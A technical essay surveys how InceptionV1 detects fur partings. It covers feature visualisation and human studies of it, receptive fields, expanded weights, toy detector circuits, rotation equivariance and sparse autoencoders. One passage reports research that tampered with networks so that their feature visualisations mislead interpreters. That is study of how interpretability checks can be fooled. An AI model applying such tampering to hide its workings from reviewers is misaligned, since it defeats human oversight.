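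The image does not show how often such a pattern occurs in photographs, or what causes the unit's more moderate responses. It may also miss other causes of strong responses. Unit 55 in mixed4e responds to cats and foxes but also to car bodies, and the 2017 team saw the car bodies only after adding the diversity term. A unit whose image convincingly shows parted fur may therefore also respond to something else.

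### Tests with human participants

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such pictures help people predict a unit's behaviour. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly over the one that activated it very little. As a guide, they also saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it least. These eighteen images were either all optimised or all photographs.

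In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs. With no guide, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When the guide was a single strongly activating image, accuracy was about 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph.

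One objection is that the test favours photographs, because the participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues answered that such explanations are meant to predict how units behave on natural images. This is a fair answer, and it means that an optimised picture of fur should always have dataset examples beside it. But 82% is still far above chance, and the optimised images were made for whole channels, which may have hidden the layout that some units respond to.

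The main argument for optimised images is that they isolate what causes a unit to respond. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this directly. Across all conditions, 323 online participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Accuracy was about 67% with optimised images, between 66% and 67% with the alternatives, which included photographs, and 60% with no guide.

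The result is less informative about early layers. The square is about as large as the widest receptive field in mixed3b, so it would hide nearly all of a unit's input at one position. The test could not show whether people had understood how strokes must be arranged inside that patch. It also sampled units only from the three-by-three and pooling branches, while fur detectors are concentrated in the five-by-five branch.

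In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the photograph-choosing task to nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Photographs helped more than optimised images for every network, with accuracies of about 80% in the easiest version of the task. They then made the task harder for two versions of ResNet-50 by using photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the highest-activating ones. Accuracy dropped almost to chance with optimised images and also fell steeply with photographs.

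That finding is a strong reason not to assume that an image that maximises a unit's response also explains its ordinary responses. But the harder test did not include InceptionV1, and Zimmermann and colleagues point out that researchers had tuned the visualisation method mainly for that network. To compensate, they automatically adjusted two of the method's most important settings for each network. With optimised images, even the best of the newer networks, a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, did not significantly outperform InceptionV1. The pictures in the 2020 survey therefore come from one of the networks on which the method works best.

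### Can the pictures be misleading?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, made networks whose feature visualisations are unrelated to their ordinary behaviour. They gave InceptionV1 a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from images undergoing optimisation with 99.49% accuracy. A few extra units use the classifier's output to switch a unit's behaviour between the two cases. For example, a unit can respond to feathers in photographs but produce a doughnut when visualised. Altering every unit in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a layer of ResNet-50, they made all 512 units produce nearly the same visualisation with no loss of accuracy.

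Such tampering requires access to the network, and nobody suspects it in the InceptionV1 that Olah's group studied. In a more relevant experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used the unmodified network. They optimised images for units in its last layer, each of which stands for one category, and compared the activations these images caused throughout the network with those caused by photographs. They set the similarity between photographs of the same category to 1 and between photographs of different categories to 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, an optimised image was about as similar to photographs of its own category as to photographs of any other. Its similarity to photographs of its own category rose only in the last third.

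The experiment shows that an optimised image of an object, such as a cat, activates the unit for that object by a different route than a photograph does. It does not directly test optimised images for units in mixed3b, where only four layers lie between the pixels and the unit and there is less room for unusual routes. To adapt the method to fur, one could compare the mixed3a activations that make a fur unit fire on its optimised image with those that make it fire on photographs of real fur.

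The paper also argues mathematically that a function's maximum and minimum values, and the images that produce them, are not enough to predict its other responses reliably. For most kinds of function, including neural networks, there is another function of the same kind that has exactly the same extremes but behaves differently elsewhere. Even a prediction of whether a new image's response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum can therefore be wrong. For example, one unit might respond only to parted fur and another to both parted fur and basketwork, yet optimising a single image for each could produce the same image.

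Feature visualisations are limited in what they can prove by themselves, but researchers who study InceptionV1 also know its weights and can run it on any image. Geirhos and his colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and combining it with other methods such as dataset examples. On that advice, the optimised pictures of the fur units are a good reason to suspect that the units detect partings, but confirming this requires other evidence.

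### Newer methods

Several recent methods are designed to produce more natural images. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) start with photographs that activate the unit and record how strongly each channel in several earlier layers responds to them. They then optimise a new image so that its responses, sorted from lowest to highest, match those of the photographs, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For units inside the network, they weight each response by its estimated contribution to the target unit, so that a channel that is active on background grass has little influence on the image.

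CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, correctly identified the object category in 66.6% of the pictures the new method made from ResNet-50, close to its 69.1% for real photographs. Its accuracy was 12.9% for pictures made with MACO and 6.7% for those made with the 2017 method. In a study, 58 participants also rated the new pictures higher, including those of units inside the network.

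These are large improvements, but mostly in recognising whole objects. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like the others, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. Sorting the responses discards their positions, so the method should be poor at telling a V from an upside-down V. The pictures also depend on photographs chosen in advance, which makes them less useful as an independent check on dataset examples.

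Other methods use diffusion models, which generate realistic images by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for one of these models so that the resulting image activates the chosen unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) objects that prompts can only steer the image towards what words describe. This would make fur partings harder to produce, since few captions mention the angle of the hair on each side.

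Zhou's team also criticises the older methods. They argue that maximising activation produces extreme images that are unlike typical ones, and that the result mixes what the unit responds to with what the regulariser favours. Their alternative generates many images instead of one, with probabilities proportional to

```
p(x) · exp(β a(x))
```

where p(x) is how likely the image is under the diffusion model and β sets how much the activation counts. When β is zero, the method produces ordinary images. As β grows, the images shift gradually towards those that activate the feature strongly.

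Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 features from DINOv3, a 2025 vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made which images. The new method averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a prompt-based method. The new method is slower and uses more memory, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it may favour natural-looking images over unnatural ones that matter to the network.

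That drawback matters for fur because a diffusion model has learned how real coats look. It might draw a complete parting around a few converging strokes when the strokes alone would have activated the unit. *Feature Visualization* raised the same problem in 2017 about learned models of natural images: as the picture becomes more realistic, it gets harder to tell which parts come from the network under study.

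## How the network builds a parting detector from smaller fur detectors

The weights show how the network computes a fur unit's response, whereas a feature visualisation only shows an image that activates the unit. According to the survey, units in mixed3a detect small patches of fur, and a unit in mixed3b adds up their responses with weights that depend on where each patch lies. Three earlier layers turn pixels into the strokes and textures that make up the patches.

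### From pixels to patches of fur

Each unit of conv2d0 has 147 weights, in a seven-by-seven grid for each of the three colours. Many units are Gabor filters, whose weights form a few parallel stripes that alternate between positive and negative and fade towards the edge of the grid. If a Gabor filter has stripes at 60 degrees, the weighted sum of the pixel values is large where a light hair at the same angle falls on a positive stripe. If the hair falls on a negative stripe instead, the sum is negative and the unit's response is zero. The response is also zero if the hair is on the positive stripe but is darker than the coat around it.

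Units in conv2d1 remove most of this dependence on position and contrast. Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, and a conv2d1 unit that adds the outputs of a pair responds whichever side of an edge is dark. For example, the vertical-edge unit gives 3 or 0, depending on which side is dark. A unit with the opposite weights gives 0 or 3, so the sum is 3 either way. Olah's group calls these units complex Gabors, after the complex cells of the visual cortex. Between the Gabor filters and conv2d1, a pooling layer keeps only the highest response in each three-by-three neighbourhood, which further reduces the effect of small shifts.

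A complex Gabor combines filters of similar orientation, so it still distinguishes a stroke at 60 degrees from one at 120. Like the structure tensor, it preserves the angle but not which side is lighter.

Each conv2d1 unit takes input from a single position, whereas each conv2d2 unit takes input from a three-by-three grid and can combine complex Gabors at neighbouring positions. About a quarter of conv2d2 units respond best to a single long line. Others respond to textures, including stripes, hatching and fine detail. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah and colleagues note that hatching units respond the same way when the texture is rotated 90 degrees. Such a unit could detect that an area is full of fine strokes, but it could not distinguish hair at 60 degrees from hair at 150 degrees.

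The fur precursors come next, in mixed3a. The published descriptions mostly cover how the network uses them, with little detail on which earlier units feed into them. Combed fur consists of many thin strokes side by side, so the precursors are plausibly built from units for lines and stripes at one angle and units for fine texture. This is a guess based on the units in conv2d2, not on the weights.

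### How much of the image each unit covers

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives a formula for the width of a receptive field after L layers:

```
r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1),   summed over l = 1 to L
```

Here k_l is the filter width in layer l, and s_l is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. The product of the earlier strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring inputs to layer l, so a filter three inputs wide adds twice that distance to the receptive field. Pooling layers count the same way as convolutions. The table applies the formula to the filter sizes and strides that Szegedy and colleagues list, following the widest branch of each Inception module.

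| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Pixels between inputs | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| pooling | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| conv2d1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| pooling | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| mixed3a | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 59 |
| mixed3b | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 91 |

The two pooling layers account for most of the growth. Without them, the same convolutions would reach only 27 pixels in mixed3b, hardly enough to cover a parting and a useful amount of fur on each side.

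The figures for the Inception modules are upper limits, because a unit's receptive field depends on its branch. A mixed3a unit covers 27 pixels in the one-by-one branch, 43 in the three-by-three or pooling branch and 59 in the five-by-five branch. *Branch Specialization* reports that the five-by-five branch of mixed3a specialises in colour. That branch has 32 units, which include all nine of the layer's detectors for black and white against colour, so many fur precursors may belong to other branches. A fur detector in the five-by-five branch of mixed3b that took input only from 43-pixel precursors would cover 75 pixels.

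Pixels within these limits do not all affect the output equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a unit's effective receptive field is roughly Gaussian and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one, partly because central pixels have more routes to the output. With two layers of three-wide filters, for example, the middle one of the five pixels can affect the result by three routes, but each outermost pixel by only one.

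This matters for a parting because its left and right sides are close together. The five positions across a mixed3b grid are 8 pixels apart, so the first and last are separated by 32 pixels. Two precursors at those positions would overlap by 27 pixels if each covered 59 pixels, or by 11 if each covered 43. Hair from one side of the parting would then reach precursors on the other side. If their effective fields are much narrower, as Luo et al. suggest, the two sides are easier to separate.

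### Reading a grid of weights

There are 25 weights between any unit in mixed3a and any unit in the five-by-five branch of mixed3b, one for each position in a five-by-five grid. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show these weights from a detector of small curves to a detector of larger curves with the same orientation. The positive weights form an arc, with weights near or below zero around it. Detectors of small curves facing the opposite way have negative weights along the arc. The later unit therefore responds when short pieces of curve lie end to end along a longer one. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this account to set the weights of an artificial network by hand. Its units responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and angles approximately as the originals did, so the account captured most of what determines the curve detectors' responses.

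Each of the 25 weights is a sum of products of the weights into and out of the 32 intermediate channels:

```
W(p, i) = Σ V(p, c) · U(c, i),   summed over the 32 channels c
```

U(c, i) is the weight from mixed3a unit i to channel c, and V(p, c) is the weight from channel c at grid position p to the later unit. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) call the results expanded weights in *Visualizing Weights*. They prefer expanded weights to the weights on the intermediate channels, which are often polysemantic because a lot of information has to pass through few channels.

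### The published fur circuit

Each circuit diagram in the survey shows a unit, the earlier units most strongly connected to it, and the grids of weights between them. Connection strength is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the grid, so negative weights count as much as positive weights of the same size.

The survey's statement that the fur precursors "converge" implies that at least some of them prefer hair at a particular angle, and that the preferred angle changes across the grid. If they responded to fur at any angle, a unit that added them up on the left and on the right would detect a wide patch of fur, however the hairs lay. The diagram of the fur circuit is therefore evidence about how the network arranges its strongest fur inputs. It does not show how the unit responds to any photograph, and one example cannot establish that all the fur units have the same arrangement.

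A diagram of a few inputs leaves out most of the connections, since a mixed3b unit in this branch has a grid of weights for each of the 256 units in mixed3a. The survey's interactive version let readers see the 50 strongest inputs to any unit, as a safeguard against selective presentation. The other 206 have weaker weights but could still matter together. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that such circuits have a long tail of small weights and says that nobody knows how much of the explanation depends on them.

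### A toy parting detector

A small example shows how placement can turn patches of fur into a parting. Its weights are invented for illustration and do not come from InceptionV1. Precursor A prefers strokes at 60 degrees, and precursor B prefers strokes at 120. For strokes at angle t they respond as follows:

```
A(t) = max(0, cos 2(t − 60°))
B(t) = max(0, cos 2(t − 120°))
```

The detector adds B on the left and A on the right, subtracts the other two responses, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU:

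```
response = max(0, B_left + A_right − A_left − B_right − 1)
```

| Image | B left | A right | A left | B right | Total before ReLU | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-shaped parting, 120° left and 60° right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fur at 60° throughout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Fur at 90° throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Halves swapped, 60° left and 120° right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
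| Fur at 120° on the left, bare skin on the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A detector that only counted strokes would get the same totals for the parting and its swapped version, 1 for A and 1 for B, so no later calculation from those totals could separate them. The toy detector distinguishes them because its weights for A and B change sign between left and right.

The negative weights matter when contrast varies, although the responses in the table would be the same without them. If the hairs stand out twice as strongly from the coat, and the precursors respond twice as strongly, upright fur gives 1 for all four terms. Without the negative weights, the detector would then respond with 1 even though the fur has no parting. The negative weights make the four terms cancel at any contrast. The terms also cancel for crosshatching, because A and B have the same values on both sides.

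Subtracting 1 is instead meant to require fur on both sides, but it does so only approximately. At double contrast, fur at 120 degrees on the left alone gives 2 − 1 = 1, the same response as a complete parting at normal contrast. A real unit built this way could respond to half of its pattern at high contrast, so the photographs that activate it most strongly might not all show complete partings.

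The detector also responds to partings with a range of hair angles. The table below gives its response to a vertical parting as the hair leans further from the parting line, equally on both sides.

| Angle between hair and parting line | Response |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 10° | 0.19 |
| 15° | 0.73 |
| 30° | 1 |
| 45° | 0.73 |
| 60° or more | 0 |

The parting detector responds to angles between about 8 and 60 degrees. The strokes on the two sides differ most in orientation at 45 degrees, but the response is highest at 30 degrees because the hair at that angle matches the smaller fur detectors it is built from.

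A smooth fan of hair also activates the detector. Suppose the detector spreads its weights evenly over several columns on each side, and the strokes turn steadily from 144 degrees at the left edge, through upright, to 36 degrees at the right edge. On the left, B then averages 0.85 and A averages 0.07, and these values are swapped on the right. The response is about 0.57. Such a unit would therefore detect converging hair with or without a sharp line. To distinguish a parting from a smooth fan, the network would need weights that respond to how abruptly the angle changes, such as weights from units that detect the line itself.

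### What expanded weights leave out

Expanded weights leave out the ReLU on the intermediate channels, which could determine whether a parting detector responds. Suppose the network combined A and B into a single intermediate channel, max(0, A − B), and the detector added that channel on the right, subtracted it on the left and subtracted 1. Expanding the weights gives the toy detector above. For the V-shaped parting, the channel is 1 on the right and 0 on the left, because the ReLU replaces −1 with 0. The total is 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so the unit does not respond to the parting, even though its expanded weights match that pattern.

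If A and B have separate channels, the same expanded weights give the correct response of 1. An expanded grid alone therefore cannot show that a unit detects a parting. That also requires checking the intermediate channels or running the network on suitable images.

Tracing weights back two layers instead of one adds another ReLU, which is another reason the weights can be misleading. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of unit 345 in mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries between objects and responds to a change from fine to coarse detail in either direction. Unit 89 in conv2d2, which responds to fine detail, strongly affects the mixed3a units that detect these changes. It excites some and inhibits others at the same place, so its expanded weights to unit 345 nearly cancel. Someone reading those weights would wrongly conclude that fine detail does not matter to the boundary detector.

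The toy parting detector would have the same problem if a conv2d2 unit for fine strokes excited A and B equally. The detector adds B and subtracts A on the left, so the unit's two contributions would cancel there, and they would also cancel on the right. The expanded weights from the unit to the detector would be zero everywhere, even if neither A nor B could respond without the unit. Tracing a fur unit back to lines and textures therefore requires working one layer at a time.

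Because of the narrow bottleneck, a mixed3b unit has only 32 weights of its own at each grid position to set its connections to 256 earlier units. These connections cannot all vary independently, so some expanded weights may be side effects of others. For example, if a fur precursor and an eye detector feed the same intermediate channels in similar proportions, a later unit that uses the eye detector will also get a grid of weights for fur, with a similar spatial pattern.

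Researchers call such side effects interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, came to see them as a central obstacle to explaining how a network works in general, rather than on one example. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured them in a network that predicts text. The network's largest expanded weight from the word fragment "IN" increased the predicted probability of "utions" coming next, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so choosing the largest did not reliably pick out the helpful ones.

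That network has a very different design from InceptionV1, and no comparable measurement exists for the fur units. Both the optimised images and the photographs for these units show fur, so their connections from fur precursors are unlikely to all be accidental. The warning applies more to details, such as a single precursor with a large weight at an unexpected position.

The five-by-five branch may also hold only part of the relevant signal. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on all four branches of mixed3b together and found that many features were spread across them. Even the feature most concentrated in the five-by-five branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, and the features concentrated in that branch tended to be curve detectors. If the network represents fur partings with a combination of units in several branches, the circuit of any one unit explains only part of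 that representation.

### Lines that spread from a point

A simpler circuit in the same network also detects strokes that spread apart. Olah and his colleagues, in their article on equivariance, show how complex Gabors combine to form two units, one for diverging lines and one for a small circle. Both depend on the angle between each stroke and an imaginary line from the centre of the pattern to that stroke. The diverging-lines unit responds to strokes parallel to that line, and the circle unit to strokes perpendicular to it. On a three-by-three grid, the ideal patterns are:

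```
Diverging lines        Small circle

   \  |  /               /  -  \
   -  .  -               |  .  |
   /  |  \               \  -  /
```

The circle and the diverging lines each contain two strokes at each of four angles, so they have the same mix of orientations, just as the parting and its swapped version do. The network can tell them apart only by giving the same complex Gabor different weights at different positions.

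The top row of the diverging pattern is a small V-shaped parting, with a backslash on the left, a vertical stroke in the middle and a forward slash on the right. The bottom row is the same parting upside down. If the fur circuit works as the survey describes, a unit for V-shaped partings resembles the upper half of this circuit on a larger scale, with patches of fur in place of single strokes. The whole diverging pattern looks the same after a quarter turn, so it has no direction and is closer to a whorl than to a parting.

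This comparison makes the proposed fur circuit more plausible because it shows that training produced a detector for spreading strokes by arranging oriented inputs around a centre, but it does not confirm the weights of the fur units.

### Two textures on opposite sides

High-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, are the best-documented units that compare textures in two places. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes two ways such a unit could get its direction. It might combine earlier units that already have a direction, or it might combine textures without a direction from different sides.

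The weights supported the second explanation. Most of the conv2d2 units that feed detector 110 fall into two groups. One excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups feed all the high-low frequency detectors, with the weight pattern rotated to a different angle in each.

To check that the groups were real, the researchers used a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large set of grids by a few spatial patterns, each shared by a weighted group of input units. This produced two groups, which they called the high-frequency and low-frequency factors. Their spatial patterns were almost opposite, with one exciting a detector where the other inhibited it. The researchers then tested the factors with synthetic textures at different scales and angles. The high-frequency factor responded to fine patterns and the low-frequency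 factor to coarse ones, and both mostly ignored the angle.

Unit 181 in conv2d2 was at least one exception. It detects a contrast between two textures, but detector 70 used it much like the other units for fine detail. If detector 70 had used it as a ready-made border, the weights between them should have formed a positive stripe down the middle of the grid. The researchers could discover how the unit was used only by looking at individual grids, because the two factors do not fully capture it.

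The toy parting detector has the same arrangement of signs, with B and A in place of fine and coarse texture. However, a parting detector's direction depends on both the positions of its inputs and the angles those inputs prefer. Turning a high-low frequency detector by 90 degrees requires only turning its grids, but turning the parting detector by the same amount also requires replacing A and B with precursors for strokes at 150 and 30 degrees. The network therefore needs precursors at several angles to detect partings at several angles.

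Parting detectors and high-low frequency detectors should also respond at different places on a dog. A parting in an even coat has equally fine detail on both sides, so the inputs to a high-low frequency detector would cancel. The high-low frequency detector should respond at the dog's outline, where sharp fur meets a blurred background, but a parting detector would have fur on only one side there.

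Some mixed3b units combine fur with a boundary of this kind. Unit 376 detects boundaries between objects, prefers fur on one side, and receives input from high-low frequency detectors. Gorton's sparse autoencoder split it into two features with the same orientation, one for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. The weights leading to unit 376 therefore mix the inputs of both features, and its optimised image does not show which inputs belong to which feature. A unit that responds to fur partings could also be a mixture, and some of its strongest inputs could serve a feature unrelated to parting.

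## Rotated copies of the same fur detector

The toy parting detector responds to a V-shaped parting but not to the same parting upside down. Dogs in photographs have partings at many angles, and nothing in InceptionV1's design makes a detector for one angle work at another. The network therefore needs several units to detect partings at several angles, which fits the report by Olah and colleagues that the fur detectors are rotated versions of one another.

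### Why each angle needs its own unit

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, but it does not rotate them. The vertical-edge unit's three columns have weights of −1, 0 and +1. If the patch that activates it most is rotated by 90 degrees, one edge row is black and the opposite one is white. The left and right columns then contain the same three brightnesses, so they cancel and the response is 0. A unit with −1 along the black row and +1 along the white row would give 3, but training has to find those nine weights separately.

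Networks without convolution need even more copies. Olah and colleagues explain that if every unit in the first layer connects to the whole image, training produces copies of the same Gabor filters at different positions, angles and scales. Convolution makes learning far more efficient by removing the need for copies at different positions, but copies at different angles, scales and hues remain.

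The toy detector can be used to estimate roughly how many copies would cover every angle. If the whole parting turns by δ degrees, and we ignore the wedges of fur that cross the detector's midline, the response is 2 cos 2δ − 1 for turns of up to 15 degrees. Beyond 15 degrees, the negative weights lower the response further, and it reaches zero at about 24 degrees.

| Evenly spaced copies | Angle between neighbours | Largest possible mismatch | Best response at that mismatch |
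|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60° | 30° | 0 |
| 8 | 45° | 22.5° | 0.16 |
| 10 | 36° | 18° | 0.51 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 11.25° | 0.85 |

With six copies, some partings would activate none of them. The toy weights are invented, so the real fur detectors may tolerate larger or smaller rotations.

### Equivariance

A function f is equivariant to a set of transformations if, for every transformation g in the set and every input x,

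```
f(g · x) = g · f(x)
```

On the left, g changes the image before the network processes it. On the right, g changes the network's output in a matching way. For example, if g shifts the image 16 pixels to the right, a convolutional layer's map of responses moves right by the same distance.

For rotation, Olah and colleagues apply the formula to the ten curve detectors of mixed3b. Here f(x) is a list of ten numbers, the responses of the ten units at one position, and g turns the image around that position by a multiple of 36 degrees. If the units are exact rotated copies, evenly spaced, a turn of 36 degrees moves every response one place along the list. With invented values:

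```
before the turn:  (1,   0.4, 0,   0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.4)
after 36 degrees: (0.4, 1,   0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0  )
```

After ten such turns, the list returns to its original order. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) notes that invariance is the special case of equivariance in which g leaves the output unchanged. A unit that detects fur in any orientation would be invariant to rotation.

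Real families satisfy the formula only approximately. Some are missing a rotated copy, and one unit may have slightly different connections from the rest. To test a family, one can rotate images that activate one unit and check whether the other units respond in turn. Researchers have run several experiments of this kind on curve detectors, but the article on equivariance describes none for fur detectors.

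Even equivariance to shifts is imperfect. Gruver and colleagues trace much of the error to aliasing, in which sampling too coarsely turns fine detail into false coarse detail. For example, if a layer samples only every second pixel, stripes that repeat every three pixels look like stripes that repeat every six. When the real stripes shift, the false ones can shift by the wrong distance or in the wrong direction. Fine hairs are close to the limit where aliasing begins, so a fur detector's response may depend on exact pixel positions more than the response of a detector for large curves does.

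### How soon each pattern repeats

The number of copies a family needs also depends on the symmetry of its pattern. Olah and colleagues report that line detectors repeat after 180 degrees of rotation, hatching detectors after 90, and curve detectors only after the full 360. The same geometry implies a repeat angle for each kind of fur, though these angles are inferred rather than measured.

Rotating an image adds the rotation angle to every stroke's orientation, and orientations repeat every 180 degrees. Hatching has strokes at two orientations, θ and θ + 90 degrees. A quarter turn changes these to θ + 90 and θ + 180 degrees, and θ + 180 is the same orientation as θ, so the hatching looks unchanged. Combed fur has strokes at only one orientation, so it looks the same only after a half turn. If the hairs visibly taper from root to tip, a half turn reverses the taper, and the pattern repeats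 only after a full turn.

Rotating a V-shaped parting can reproduce it only if the parting line lands back on itself, which happens at 180 and 360 degrees. At 180 degrees the V is upside down, so the parting repeats only after 360 degrees.

| Pattern | Smallest turn that restores it | Different detectors among 16 rotated copies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatching | 90° | 4 | reported |
| Straight lines | 180° | 8 | reported |
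| Combed fur, roots and tips not visible | 180° | 8 | inferred |
| Combed fur, roots and tips visible | 360° | 16 | inferred |
| V-shaped parting | 360° | 16 | inferred |
| Whorl with hairs like the spokes of a wheel | any | 1 | inferred |

At the same spacing, covering every V-shaped parting takes twice as many units as covering every angle of plain combed fur.

Reflecting an even parting gives only patterns that rotation also gives, because the V is its own mirror image across the parting line. An uneven parting, however, cannot be rotated into its mirror image. For example, strokes at 120 degrees on the left and 80 on the right become 100 on the left and 60 on the right when reflected across the parting line. Detecting both versions at every angle would require two families of rotated copies. In the network's middle layers, mirrored pairs become common and rotated copies become less prominent.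 Olah and colleagues' examples include detectors for dog snouts facing left and right.

### Matching weights

If the units in a family are copies, the weights between families should match too. Let a be a unit in one layer, b a unit in the next, and T a rotation that replaces each unit with its rotated counterpart. Then

```
W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))
```

where W includes the grid of weights between the two units, and T turns that grid as well. Olah and colleagues show this in the connections from small to large curve detectors, where the spatial pattern of excitation and inhibition turns with the angle. They illustrate it with four units 90 degrees apart, and say that they picked these for their clean weights and even spacing.

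According to the formula, if the grid of weights from the 60-degree stroke precursor to the V-shaped parting detector is rotated by 90 degrees, it should match the grid from the 150-degree stroke precursor to the detector for the same parting rotated by 90 degrees. The article shows rotated weights for several families of detectors, but not for fur. A square grid fits exactly onto itself only when rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees, so the weights of units at other angles could match only approximately.

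### A network with built-in copies

Some networks enforce this equality with group convolutions, which extend weight sharing from positions to other transformations, such as rotation. Training learns one template, and the architecture supplies its rotated copies. Olah and colleagues trained such a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, on ImageNet. They constrained half the units to form families of 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation.

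In mixed3b, the researchers found counterparts of several large families from InceptionV1: curve detectors, boundary detectors, oriented fur detectors, and divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out. They consider this a successful prediction and a sign that they had not fooled themselves about the original units.

The result is some evidence that the units in the fur family are related and don't just happen to look alike, since there would be little reason to expect a single template to reproduce a collection of unrelated units. The second network also learned its weights separately, under different constraints, none of which were specific to fur. The researchers published all of the new network's features, so readers can judge the matches for themselves.

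The design guaranteed 16 copies at different angles, so only the pattern they share is informative. People who already knew which families to look for judged the match by eye, and the article reports no match scores or predictions recorded before training. A stricter test would mix visualisations from both networks and ask people who had never seen the families to pair them. Both networks also trained on the same photographs, with the same hundred or so dog categories, so the experiment cannot show whether the dogs are the reason for the fur detectors.

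The researchers also call the network's accuracy on test images "abysmal", which they attribute to making no effort to tune it. A poor classifier can still learn sensible early features, and finding fur detectors in one suggests that they are fairly easy to learn, but it can't show that they help a network classify well. The experiment is decent evidence that networks trained on ImageNet readily learn some kind of oriented fur pattern, but much weaker evidence about which pattern they learn.

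The built-in copies could help to show whether the template detects plain combed fur or a V-shaped parting. If it detects combed fur, copies 180 degrees apart detect the same thing, and the family contains only eight different detectors. Opposite copies of a parting detector should respond differently to the same V. Pictures optimised for a whole channel can hide this difference, so images made for a single position, or drawings of partings, would be a better test.

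### Finding families automatically

Gruver and colleagues criticise the 2020 approach for requiring people to inspect units by hand. Their alternative measures how much a network's output changes under a tiny shift or rotation, after undoing the change that perfect equivariance would produce. They applied it to hundreds of networks, but it is poorly suited to finding families like the fur detectors. For a rotation, their published code turns each unit's map back to its original angle but does not swap units, so it would count a perfect family of rotated detectors as an error.

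Gorton's 2024 group crosscoder does search for such swaps. It extends the sparse autoencoder to 32 versions of each photograph: 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and the mirror image of each. For a chosen point in the photograph, Gorton records the activity of mixed3b at the matching point in every version. An encoder takes only the activity for the original photograph and converts it into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each strength by a vector stored for that feature and sums the results to predict the activity for all 32 versions. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction plus a penalty that grows with the feature strengths and the lengths of their vectors.

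The layer has 480 units, so each feature's vector has 15,360 numbers, in 32 blocks of 480. Rotating a feature only requires rearranging its blocks. To compare two features, Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements of one and keeps the best match with the other, so that detectors for the same pattern at different angles count as nearly identical. This separated the families more clearly than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did.

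In the paper's text, Gorton names only one of the resulting clusters, "divots and corners", and does not discuss fur. The paper therefore supports a fur family only indirectly, because its method recovered much of the human taxonomy that includes this family. Gorton gives no numerical score for how well the clusters match the taxonomy.

Comparing the blocks within one feature also shows its symmetry. In a curve feature, a block matches itself only after a full turn, while in a line feature, number 295, blocks half a turn apart also match. The same comparison could distinguish combed fur from a parting. Combed fur without visible tips should match after half a turn, as lines do, and a V-shaped parting only after a full turn, as curves do. Mirror-image blocks would also show whether the parting is even. However, symmetry alone cannot identify the pattern, because an even V and a simple arc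 have the same symmetries.

Storing a block for every transformation makes the vectors long. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) use a more compact method in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They train one autoencoder to give the same features for every rotation of an image, and separately learn a matrix M that predicts how the layer's activity changes when the image turns by 90 degrees. Applying M twice predicts a half turn. The ten curve detectors fit the same scheme. If they were a perfect family, the matrix for a 36-degree turn would move each unit's response to the next unit.

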